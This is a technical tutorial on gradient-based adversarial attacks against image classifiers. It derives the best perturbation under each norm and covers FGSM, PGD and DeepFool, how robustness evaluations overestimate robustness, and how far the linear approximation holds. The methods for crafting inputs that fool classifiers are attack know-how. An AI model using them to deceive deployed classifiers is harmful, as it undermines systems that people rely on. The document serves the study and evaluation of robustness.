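# Gradient-based adversarial attacks: why the gradient gives the best small perturbation, and when following it fails

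## An attack as a search for the largest loss

An adversarial attack is a method of finding a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model's output wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the change shifts pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered inputs adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found them for every network and every image they tried.

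The direction of a change to the input matters far more than its size. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a simple linear classifier to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square). Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still received the right label. Most attacks take the direction from a gradient, the vector of partial derivatives that gives how fast the model's error grows as each input number changes. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) used gradients this way to assess the security of several common kinds of classifier.

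### A classifier and its input gradient

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes one score for each of K classes. These scores z₁, …, z_K are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which users read as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

If y is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is L(x, y) = −log p_y, where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when the model gives the true class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

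Training lowers this loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes x, so the relevant derivative is the input gradient ∇L, taken with respect to x. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for cross-entropy:

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + the sum over all i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇zᵢ.

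A step along this vector lowers the true class's logit and raises the others, with larger increases for the wrong classes that already have a high probability.

A toy classifier with two pixels makes this concrete. Let the classes be "day" and "night", with logits

z₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ (day) and z₂ = 2.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ (night).

The picture x = (0.6, 0.5) shows a day scene. Its logits are 2.2 for "day" and 0.8 for the other class, so the model predicts "day" with a margin (the true class's logit minus the highest other logit) of 1.4. Softmax gives "day" a probability of 0.802, and the loss is 0.220. The input gradient is 0.198 × (−4, −3), or about (−0.79, −0.59), so darkening either pixel raises the loss, and darkening the first raises it faster. This toy model is linear, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers share deep networks' vulnerability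 to adversarial examples.

### The largest loss and the smallest change

Write δ for the change, or perturbation, and ε for the budget that limits its size. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For images, every pixel of x + δ must usually also stay in its valid range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat existing attacks as different attempts at this maximisation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single gradient step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many, returning to the allowed set after each.

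The same question has a twin, which fixes the outcome and asks for the price:

minimise ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the model misclassifies x + δ.

Szegedy and colleagues framed their search in this form, with a chosen wrong label as the target. Finding the smallest successful perturbation exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss towards the chosen label, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful perturbation. This procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss generally isn't, so the result is an approximation.

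Both problems need a norm ‖δ‖ to measure size, and three are common. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. The perturbations within budget form a "ball", whose shape depends on the norm. With two pixels, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its tips on the axes, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε. For equal ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square. The gaps become large in high dimensions. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball lies at an ℓ2 distance of 28ε from the centre, so budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such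 distance perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

In the toy example, the two answers are equally likely along the line 4x₁ + 3x₂ = 2.5. As each ball grows around (0.6, 0.5), the point where it first touches the line gives the smallest change that reaches it. The square touches at ε = 0.2, with its corner at (0.4, 0.3). The disc touches at ε = 0.28. The diamond touches at ε = 0.35, with its tip at (0.25, 0.5), where only the first pixel has changed.

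With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the largest reachable loss is 0.403 and the answer is still "day". With a budget of 0.25, the largest reachable loss is 0.883 and the answer changes to "night". An input withstands a budget ε exactly when its minimum distance is greater than ε, so solving the minimum-distance problem also determines which budgets the input withstands.

High loss corresponds exactly to a wrong answer only when there are two classes. With three classes, of which the first is the true one, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give a correct answer with a loss of 0.92, while 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a wrong answer with a lower loss of 0.80. Cross-entropy is thus a surrogate loss, which an attacker maximises in place of the yes-or-no function that records whether the model errs. Gradient ascent does not work on the yes-or-no function because its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

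### What the attacker knows and wants

Computing ∇L requires the model's architecture and weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, sometimes just the predicted label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends that evaluators assume the attacker has full knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when everything except a replaceable key is public. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. But a model that withstands the particular white-box attack an evaluator ran may still be vulnerable to a black-box attack.

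An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with a label chosen beforehand. *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. With K classes, the untargeted minimum distance is the smallest of the K − 1 targeted minimum distances. Evaluators therefore often run targeted attacks even when any error would do. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the target then only steers the search, and any misclassification found along the way counts.

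### Why the evidence runs one way

A model's resistance to attack is usually summarized by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly would require ruling out an adversarial example at every point of the ball around every input. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes this as intractable in general. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. If a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 40 of those, the robust accuracy is at most 50%. A better attack may lower this bound to 45% or to 10%, and no attack can raise it.

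The bound holds in only one direction because only a successful attack settles whether an adversarial example exists. A success produces a specific input, and anyone can check that the change is within budget and run the model once to confirm that the label is wrong, assuming that so small a change has left the true class alone. A failed attack shows only that one search, from certain starting points and for a certain number of steps, found nothing, either because no adversarial example exists or because the search missed it. The failure is informative only to the extent that the attack would probably have found an example if one existed, and for a new kind of defence nobody knows that probability in advance. Random trials are especially weak evidence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues calculate that a million of them have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in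 a billion.

Published evaluations often miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein ran a fixed set of four attacks on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 of the models it was lower by more than 10%. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports two attacks on a single MNIST classifier that gave upper bounds on robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points apart. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues altered 13 published defences so that an adversarial example was certain to exist, then tested whether each defence's original evaluation could find it. Eleven of the 13 evaluations failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) counts 13 defences with overestimated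 robustness that came out after the field had published evaluation guidelines.

Testing at a single budget ε can also mislead, even with a strong attack. Scionis and colleagues plot robust accuracy against ε and find that the curves of different models cross. When they changed ε from the benchmark's standard value, 17 defences for CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. Their curves are also upper bounds on robust accuracy, because each attack returns a distance at least as large as the true minimum.

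A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof. Complete verifiers can supply one. These are programs that, given enough time, either find an allowed adversarial example or prove that there is none. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used formal verification to construct adversarial examples of provably minimal size.

### What the shape of the loss guarantees

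The reliability of a gradient search depends mostly on whether the loss is smooth and concave as a function of δ.

A function is smooth if its gradient changes gradually, meaning there is a constant β such that the gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. Non-smooth functions typically have kinks where the slope jumps. The ReLU unit, a standard building block of neural networks, outputs max(0, a) and has a kink at a = 0.

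A function is concave if the straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph, as with a single dome. A non-concave function may have several hills, and gradient ascent that starts on the wrong one ends at a lower peak. Every local maximum of a concave function is a global maximum, because each tangent plane lies on or above the whole graph, so the gradient at one point limits the function's value everywhere. At a maximum on the edge of the ball, the gradient may not be zero, but δ is still optimal if no allowed move from it has a positive inner product with the gradient. Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, proves the corresponding facts for minimising convex functions, and flipping the sign gives the ones an attacker needs.

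For concave functions, the number of steps t also limits how far projected gradient ascent can end up from the maximum. If the function is β-smooth, steps of size 1/β bring its value to within a constant divided by t of the maximum. If it has kinks but bounded slopes, a suitable step size brings its value at the average of the points visited to within a constant divided by √t of the maximum. Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes twice as many steps in the smooth case and four times as many with kinks. Neither rate depends directly on the number of pixels.

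On a smooth function that isn't concave, gradient steps are only guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient's length is at most τ, within a number of steps proportional to 1/τ². Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017) note in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* that reaching such a point is "certainly insufficient for any type of optimality", because it may be a low local maximum, a saddle point or even a local minimum. Finding the global maximum of an arbitrary smooth function can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension. For example, if a function is flat except for one narrow bump, gradients on the flat part are zero and don't show where the bump is, so the search can only find it by luck. If the bump fits in one cell of a grid with ten cells along each of 784 axes, it could be in any of 10⁷⁸⁴ cells.

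When the loss has both kinks and several hills, even the local guarantee weakens. Getting near a point with a small gradient can take a number of steps exponential in the dimension, as *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2021) proves with functions built from affine maps, projections, Euclidean norms and maxima. A looser goal is still feasible, which is to find a point where some weighted average of the gradients within a radius r has length at most τ. Known methods need on the order of 1/(rτ³) gradient queries for this. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski, 2026) proves that essentially no method using only function values and gradients can do better in the worst case.

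A network's loss is generally non-concave in its input, and ReLU units also make it non-smooth, so theory gives an attacker few guarantees of finding the largest loss. But that theory describes the worst case, using functions designed to be difficult, and a particular loss may be much easier to maximise. For example, the toy classifier's loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), is convex in the margin m. It is still easy to maximise, because it increases as m decreases and m is linear in the pixels.

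Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples within the budget but its input gradients do not lead an attack to them. This matters when measuring robustness because the set of successful perturbations may be as large as it would be without masking, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues stress. An attacker may still reach that set by switching to a different loss function or by using only queries.

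## The best small step under each norm

If the loss L is differentiable at x, it behaves almost like a linear function for small enough changes δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

Here g = ∇L is the input gradient at x, and g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d is an inner product. The attacker's problem then simplifies to maximising g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) notes that the approximation error is of order ε² for a smooth loss. The gain is of order ε, so when ε is small, the best step for the linear function is nearly the best for the true loss.

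### Maximising a linear function over a ball

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms belong to one family. For any p ≥ 1,

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows. Each p has a partner q that satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. The partner of 2 is 2 itself, and 1 and ∞ are partners of each other. Hölder's inequality connects the two norms:

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p.

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the proof starts from the inequality ab ≤ a^p/p + b^q/q, which holds for non-negative a and b, with equality only when a^p = b^q. Let aᵢ = |δᵢ|/‖δ‖_p and bᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖_q for each pixel i. The aᵢ^p sum to 1, and so do the bᵢ^q, so the products aᵢbᵢ sum to at most 1/p + 1/q = 1. Multiplying by ‖δ‖_p‖g‖_q gives the inequality to be proved.

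No step within budget can therefore gain more than ε‖g‖_q. To gain exactly that much, δ must use the whole budget, each δᵢ must have the same sign as gᵢ, and aᵢ^p must equal bᵢ^q for every pixel. Solving for δᵢ, and using q/p = q − 1, gives

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1).

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove this formula in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. They separately check the cases p = 1 and p = ∞, where several steps may be equally good.

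The quantity ‖g‖_q is the dual norm of g, the largest inner product of g with a vector whose p-norm is one. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other (*Practical Topics in Optimization*, 2025). Every norm has a dual, so the result extends beyond the p-norms. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states in general form that, to first order, the best attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

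### The step for each norm

The table gives the best step under each of the three common norms, with a worked example for g = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1.

| Norm that limits δ | Best step | Gain | Step in the example | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ε g/‖g‖₂ | ε‖g‖₂ | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | 0.320 |
| ℓ∞ | ε sign(g) | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| ℓ1 | ε on the pixel with the largest gradient entry, with that entry's sign | ε‖g‖∞ | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.3 |

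Under the ℓ∞ norm each pixel can move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move, so every pixel should move by the full ε, however small its gradient entry. Under the ℓ1 norm all pixels share a single budget. Moving pixel i by one unit in the direction that increases the loss raises the linearized loss by |gᵢ|, so the whole budget should go to the pixel with the largest |gᵢ|. If several pixels tie, any split among them is equally good. Pixels also share a budget under the ℓ2 norm, but large changes to one pixel use it up disproportionately fast, so the best step moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry.

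Other values of p give steps in between. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) uses the general formula to move gradually from the ℓ2 step to the ℓ∞ step. With p = 4, each pixel changes in proportion to the cube root of its gradient entry. In the example, this gives the step (0.093, −0.065, 0.051), with a gain of 0.370.

The gradient is guaranteed to be the direction of steepest ascent only under ℓ2 distance, though textbooks often omit this condition. If the attacker in the example has an ℓ∞ budget and scales the gradient down until it fits, the step is (0.1, −0.033, 0.017), and the gain is 0.342 instead of the best possible 0.45. The first pixel changes by the full amount allowed, but the second changes by only a third of that amount and the third by a sixth. Scaling the gradient to fit the ℓ1 ball gains 0.228 instead of 0.3.

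Scaling the gradient to fit the ℓ∞ limit tends to waste more of the possible gain as the number of pixels grows, because the largest gradient entry determines how far all the other inputs can move. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers. If the gradient entries were independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the largest would typically have a magnitude of about 3.7 standard deviations, and the scaled gradient would achieve only about a third of the possible gain.

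The angle between the gradient and its sign vector measures how different the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ steps are. Its cosine is

cos θ = g·sign(g) / (‖g‖₂ ‖sign(g)‖₂) = ‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂),

provided that no gradient entry is zero. The cosine is 1 when all entries have the same size, and it approaches 1/√d when a single entry dominates. For Gaussian entries it is close to √(2/π), or about 0.80, because that is the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1. This corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. In the three-pixel example the cosine is 0.81.

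Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, regard this angle as a bias that makes sign-based attacks inefficient. They rescale the gradient to the ℓ2 length of the sign step, then clip any pixel that exceeds its limit. In the example, the rescaled gradient is (0.162, −0.054, 0.027). Its gain of 0.555 exceeds the sign step's 0.45 only because the first pixel breaks the ℓ∞ limit, and clipping that pixel to 0.1 reduces the gain to 0.368. For a single full-size step under an ℓ∞ limit, then, the sign vector is the exact solution to the linear problem, not a biased substitute for the gradient.

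The rescaled gradient is easier to justify in attacks that take many small steps, since early steps end well inside the ball, where the limit does not yet matter. Cheng and colleagues report gains over sign-based attacks of up to 27.5%, and 9.5% on average, when they computed perturbations on one model and tried them on others. Fooling other models is a different goal from raising the first model's loss as far as possible.

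### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the ℓ∞ step as an attack and named it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇L).

It needs one gradient, which the backpropagation algorithm computes at about the cost of a training step on a single image.

For logistic regression with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst case at any budget, small or large. Write the classes as y = 1 and y = −1, and let the model have weights w and offset b. Its margin is m = y(w·x + b), and its loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). As with the "day" and "night" classifier in the previous section, the attacker only has to minimise m, which is linear in x. The lowest margin within an ℓ∞ budget of ε is m − ε‖w‖₁, and the largest loss is therefore

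log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

The gradient of the loss is a positive multiple of −yw at every point, so its signs never change and a single step reaches the optimum. The same argument works for any other norm, with the dual norm of w in place of ‖w‖₁.

For the "day" and "night" classifier, w = (4, 3), so ‖w‖₁ = 7. With a budget of 0.1, the formula gives a largest loss of 0.403, the same value found earlier. The linear approximation gives only 0.359 because the true loss curves upwards, but the step is still optimal.

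This argument fails with three or more classes, even if every logit is linear. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so its direction changes as x moves and those probabilities change. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that a single perturbation usually can't align with the weight vectors of all the classes.

A small example shows how FGSM can miss. Take an input with two pixels and three classes, and let the logits after a change δ be

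- 0 for the true class,
- −1 + δ₁ + δ₂ for class A,
- −3 + 5δ₁ − 5δ₂ for class B.

At δ = 0 the model gives class A a probability of 0.26 and class B only 0.035, so class A dominates the gradient, which is (0.44, 0.08). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, FGSM raises both pixels by 0.4. The logits become 0, −0.2 and −3, so the model still classifies the input correctly, with a loss of 0.63. Raising the first pixel and lowering the second by the same amount would have given logits of 0, −1 and 1, and the model would have wrongly chosen class B, with a loss of 1.41.

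The loss in this example is a convex function of δ, so its maximum lies at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. There are 2^d corners, and FGSM chooses one using only the gradient at the centre, so it can pick the wrong one. For a model with linear logits, an attacker can avoid this problem by treating each wrong class separately. The difference between that class's logit and the true class's logit is linear in δ, so one sign step for each wrong class is enough to determine whether any perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification.

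### What limits on pixel values change

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so a white pixel can't get brighter. So far we have ignored this limit and let the attacker move every pixel in either direction. The effect of the limit depends on the norm. Suppose the first pixel in the three-pixel example is at 0.95, so it can rise by only 0.05, and the other two are at 0.5.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the allowed set is still a box, but with some sides closer to the centre. The best step moves each pixel as far as its side allows, so clipping the sign step to the valid range gives the exact solution. In the example, this is (0.05, −0.1, 0.1), with a gain of 0.30.

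Clipping is not optimal under the ℓ2 norm, because it leaves part of the pixels' shared budget unused. In the example, the clipped step gains 0.189. If the attacker scales up the changes to the other two pixels until the ℓ2 length is 0.1 again, the step becomes (0.05, −0.077, 0.039) and gains 0.247.

The change is largest under the ℓ1 norm, where the best step no longer changes only one pixel. Croce and Hein (2021) derive this step in *Mind the Box*. The attacker ranks the pixels by the size of their gradient entries, then moves each in turn as far as it can go until the budget runs out. In the example, the first pixel rises by 0.05 and the second falls by 0.05, for a gain of 0.20.

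Budgets under the ℓ1 norm are usually large, so the best step changes many pixels. Croce and Hein use ε = 12 for CIFAR-10, where no pixel can move by more than 1. For an image with uniformly random pixel values, they calculate that the best step changes more than 2ε pixels on average, or more than 24 here, because a random pixel can move only 0.5 on average in the direction given by the gradient. Earlier ℓ1 attacks also changed many pixels per step, but they did so as a rule of thumb to make faster progress.

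### The distance to a linear boundary

Hölder's inequality also answers the attacker's other question, which is how small a successful perturbation can be. Consider a linear model with two classes and the decision function f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign gives the predicted class. To reach the boundary f = 0, a perturbation must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). Since |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, its size must be at least

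|f(x)| / ‖w‖_q,

and the best step from the formula above attains this bound. The minimum distance is thus the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. For the "day" and "night" classifier, dividing the margin of 1.4 by 7, 5 and 4 gives the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 distances that the previous section found geometrically.

With more classes, the attacker computes this distance for each wrong class k and takes the smallest. Each calculation uses the logit difference z_y − z_k and the weight difference w_k − w_y, where w_k holds the weights of class k. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest logit. In the three-class example above, class A trails the true class by 1 and its weight difference has an ℓ1 norm of 2, so its ℓ∞ distance is 1/2 = 0.5. Class B trails by 3, but its weight difference has an ℓ1 norm of 10, so its distance is only 3/10 = 0.3. A budget of 0.4 was therefore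 enough to reach class B but not class A.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this calculation into an attack on neural networks. The method replaces each logit with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the nearest class boundary of the resulting linear model, and moves onto it. The network's boundary is usually somewhere else, so the method repeats these steps from the new point until the predicted class changes.

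With a single input number and two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding a root. If f(x) = x² − 2 and the search starts at x = 2, the first step goes to 1.5 and the second to 1.417. The boundary is at √2 ≈ 1.414. The steps approach it without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end. Here, doing so after the second step moves the point to 1.405, on the other side of the boundary.

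DeepFool is greedy. Each step is the shortest from the current point according to the linear model, but the sum of the steps need not be the shortest route from the original image. Its inventors say that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. In their experiments, it found much smaller perturbations than FGSM, measured by the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 length to the image's. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the ratio was 0.20 with DeepFool, 1.0 with FGSM and 0.25 with the much slower optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. For GoogLeNet, a large network for classifying photographs, it was 0.0019 with DeepFool and 0.047 with FGSM.

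The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because, as Carlini and Wagner stress, its designers intended it for the ℓ∞ norm and for speed, not for finding the smallest perturbation. But the difference in norms probably explains only a little of the gap. To reach a linear boundary, the sign step must be 1/cos θ times as long in ℓ2 as the best step, a factor of only 1.25 for a gradient with Gaussian entries. The choice of ε probably matters more. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM the same ε for every image in a dataset, just large enough to make the network misclassify 90% of them, so most images received a larger perturbation than necessary. DeepFool adapted the size to each image.

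### The first results and the dimension argument

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, they argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because the networks are too linear. Part of their evidence was the success of FGSM itself, which is built on a linear approximation. Many researchers at the time suspected that strong nonlinearity was the cause.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The digits are almost purely black and white, and people can still read them easily after this change. A logistic regression model trained to separate 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of the original images and 99% of the altered ones. A softmax classifier without hidden layers, trained on all ten digits, misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest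 of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% with ε = 0.1, on images rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" contrasts these models with a radial basis function network, which is much less linear because it gives confident answers only near certain stored points. The network still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial MNIST examples, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%. This fits the linear explanation of adversarial examples, although the network is also a weak classifier with low confidence across almost all of the input space.

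"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the size of the effect to the number of input dimensions. Let a linear unit have n weights with an average absolute value of a. The sign step changes the unit's output by ε‖w‖₁ = εan. This change grows in proportion to n, while the change to each pixel stays at ε, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large one.

Random noise of the same size has a far weaker effect because the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. If each pixel moves by +ε or −ε at random, the average change in the output is zero and its standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂. The sign step changes the output by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times that standard deviation. For Gaussian weights this ratio is about 0.8√n, which is about 22 for an MNIST image and 44 for a CIFAR-10 image.

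Training on random noise should therefore do little to prepare a network for FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training one maxout network on digits with ±ε added to each pixel at random, and another on digits with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. They misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, about the same as the 89.4% for ordinary training. Training on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples reduced that error rate to 17.9%. So the direction of the perturbations matters in training too, but the 17.9% measures resistance to one-step attacks only.

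Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the dimension argument. They point out that a linear unit's ordinary output w·x also grows in proportion to n if the typical weights and pixel values stay the same, so the ratio of the adversarial change to the output stays constant. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Per pixel this is about 0.16 in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels made the classifier no easier to fool.

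They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100×100 pixels. Its left half is random noise, and its right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image to the decision boundary therefore turns its right half grey, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes. This shows that linearity and high dimension are not enough by themselves to produce adversarial examples.

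Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also correct the argument by noting that typical weights shrink as the input dimension d grows. Training usually starts with random weights whose size is proportional to 1/√d, which keeps signal strength roughly constant from layer to layer. The sum of the absolute values of d such weights grows like √d, so the effect of a sign step should grow like √d rather than d. They prove this for a wide class of ReLU networks before training, both fully connected and convolutional, almost regardless of architecture.

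These findings are compatible because the minimum distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. In Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, the weights look like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, so enlarging the image increases the margin as fast as ‖w‖₁, and the distance stays the same. In an untrained network, the weights have no relation to the image. The logits stay about the same size as d grows, while the ℓ1 norm of the gradient increases, so the boundary gets closer.

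Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how input dimension affects trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on the size, but the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d after training, and the networks became easier to attack. Training on adversarial examples weakened this growth and, at high enough strength, removed it, though by then accuracy had begun to fall. Copied pixels contain no new information, and a network that first averaged the copies would be no more vulnerable than one trained on the originals. The extra vulnerability in this experiment therefore came from the weights that ordinary training produced, not from high dimension itself.

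## How far the linear estimate can be trusted

The estimate L(x) + g·δ becomes exact only as the budget shrinks to zero, but attackers use a fixed budget, such as 8/255 per pixel. The faster the gradient changes between x and the edge of the ball, the further a single gradient step can fall short of the largest loss within that budget. In this section, ‖·‖ means the ℓ2 norm unless a subscript gives another.

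### The bound for a smooth loss

Suppose the loss is β-smooth, so its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Travel in a straight line from x to x + δ. A fraction t of the way along, the loss rises at the rate ∇L(x + tδ)·δ, which differs from g·δ by at most βt‖δ‖². Integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ| ≤ β‖δ‖²/2.

No perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of ε can therefore raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖ + βε²/2, and the gradient step εg/‖g‖ raises it by at least ε‖g‖ − βε²/2. These bounds differ by βε², so the gradient step achieves an increase within βε² of the maximum. The predicted increase is ε‖g‖, so the possible shortfall is a small fraction of it when ε is much smaller than ‖g‖/β, which is the shortest distance over which the gradient could fall to zero.

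For example, suppose that changing two pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by δ₁ + 2δ₁δ₂. The gradient is (1 + 2δ₂, 2δ₁), which equals (1, 0) at the centre, so β = 2 and ‖g‖/β = 0.5. The gradient step changes only the first pixel and raises the loss by ε. Raising both pixels raises the loss more because of the product term.

| Budget ε | Gain of the gradient step | Best possible gain | Share achieved | Angle between the two steps | Largest shortfall the bound allows |
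|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 98% | 11° | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 77% | 30° | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.760 | 57% | 36° | 2 |

At the smallest budget, the gradient step falls short of the maximum loss by 0.002, a tenth of what the bound allows. To gain from curvature, an attacker has to turn away from the gradient, which reduces the linear increase in loss. A turn through a small angle θ, in radians, reduces that increase by about ε‖g‖θ²/2 and adds at most about βε²θ from curvature. The largest net gain is therefore at most about β²ε³/(2‖g‖), which is 0.002 in the example. So for small budgets the linear estimate of the loss can be off by order ε², but the step it recommends misses the maximum by only order ε³.

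Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the sign step has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, and the same argument bounds its shortfall by βdε². For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255 (about 0.03), that length is 1.74. When the gradient entries have similar sizes, the relevant comparison is between ‖g‖/β and this length rather than ε.

Curvature can also make a full-size step too long. If the loss curves downwards along the gradient with second derivative −κ, a step of length t raises the loss by t‖g‖ − κt²/2. This increase is largest at t = ‖g‖/κ, and a step twice that long leaves the loss unchanged. *SORA* (2026) uses a quadratic model of this kind to choose the step size when training networks on one-step attacks.

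### When the gradient is zero

Where g = 0, the linear estimate offers no direction at all. Near such a point a twice-differentiable loss behaves like

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where the Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Because H is symmetric, it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it only stretches or flips, and the stretching factors λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are its eigenvalues. If δ has components c₁, …, c_d along these directions, then δᵀHδ = λ₁c₁² + … + λ_dc_d². The cᵢ² sum to at most ε², so when λ₁ is positive, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on the first eigenvector, for a gain of λ₁ε²/2. If λ₁ is negative, x is a local maximum and every small step lowers the loss.

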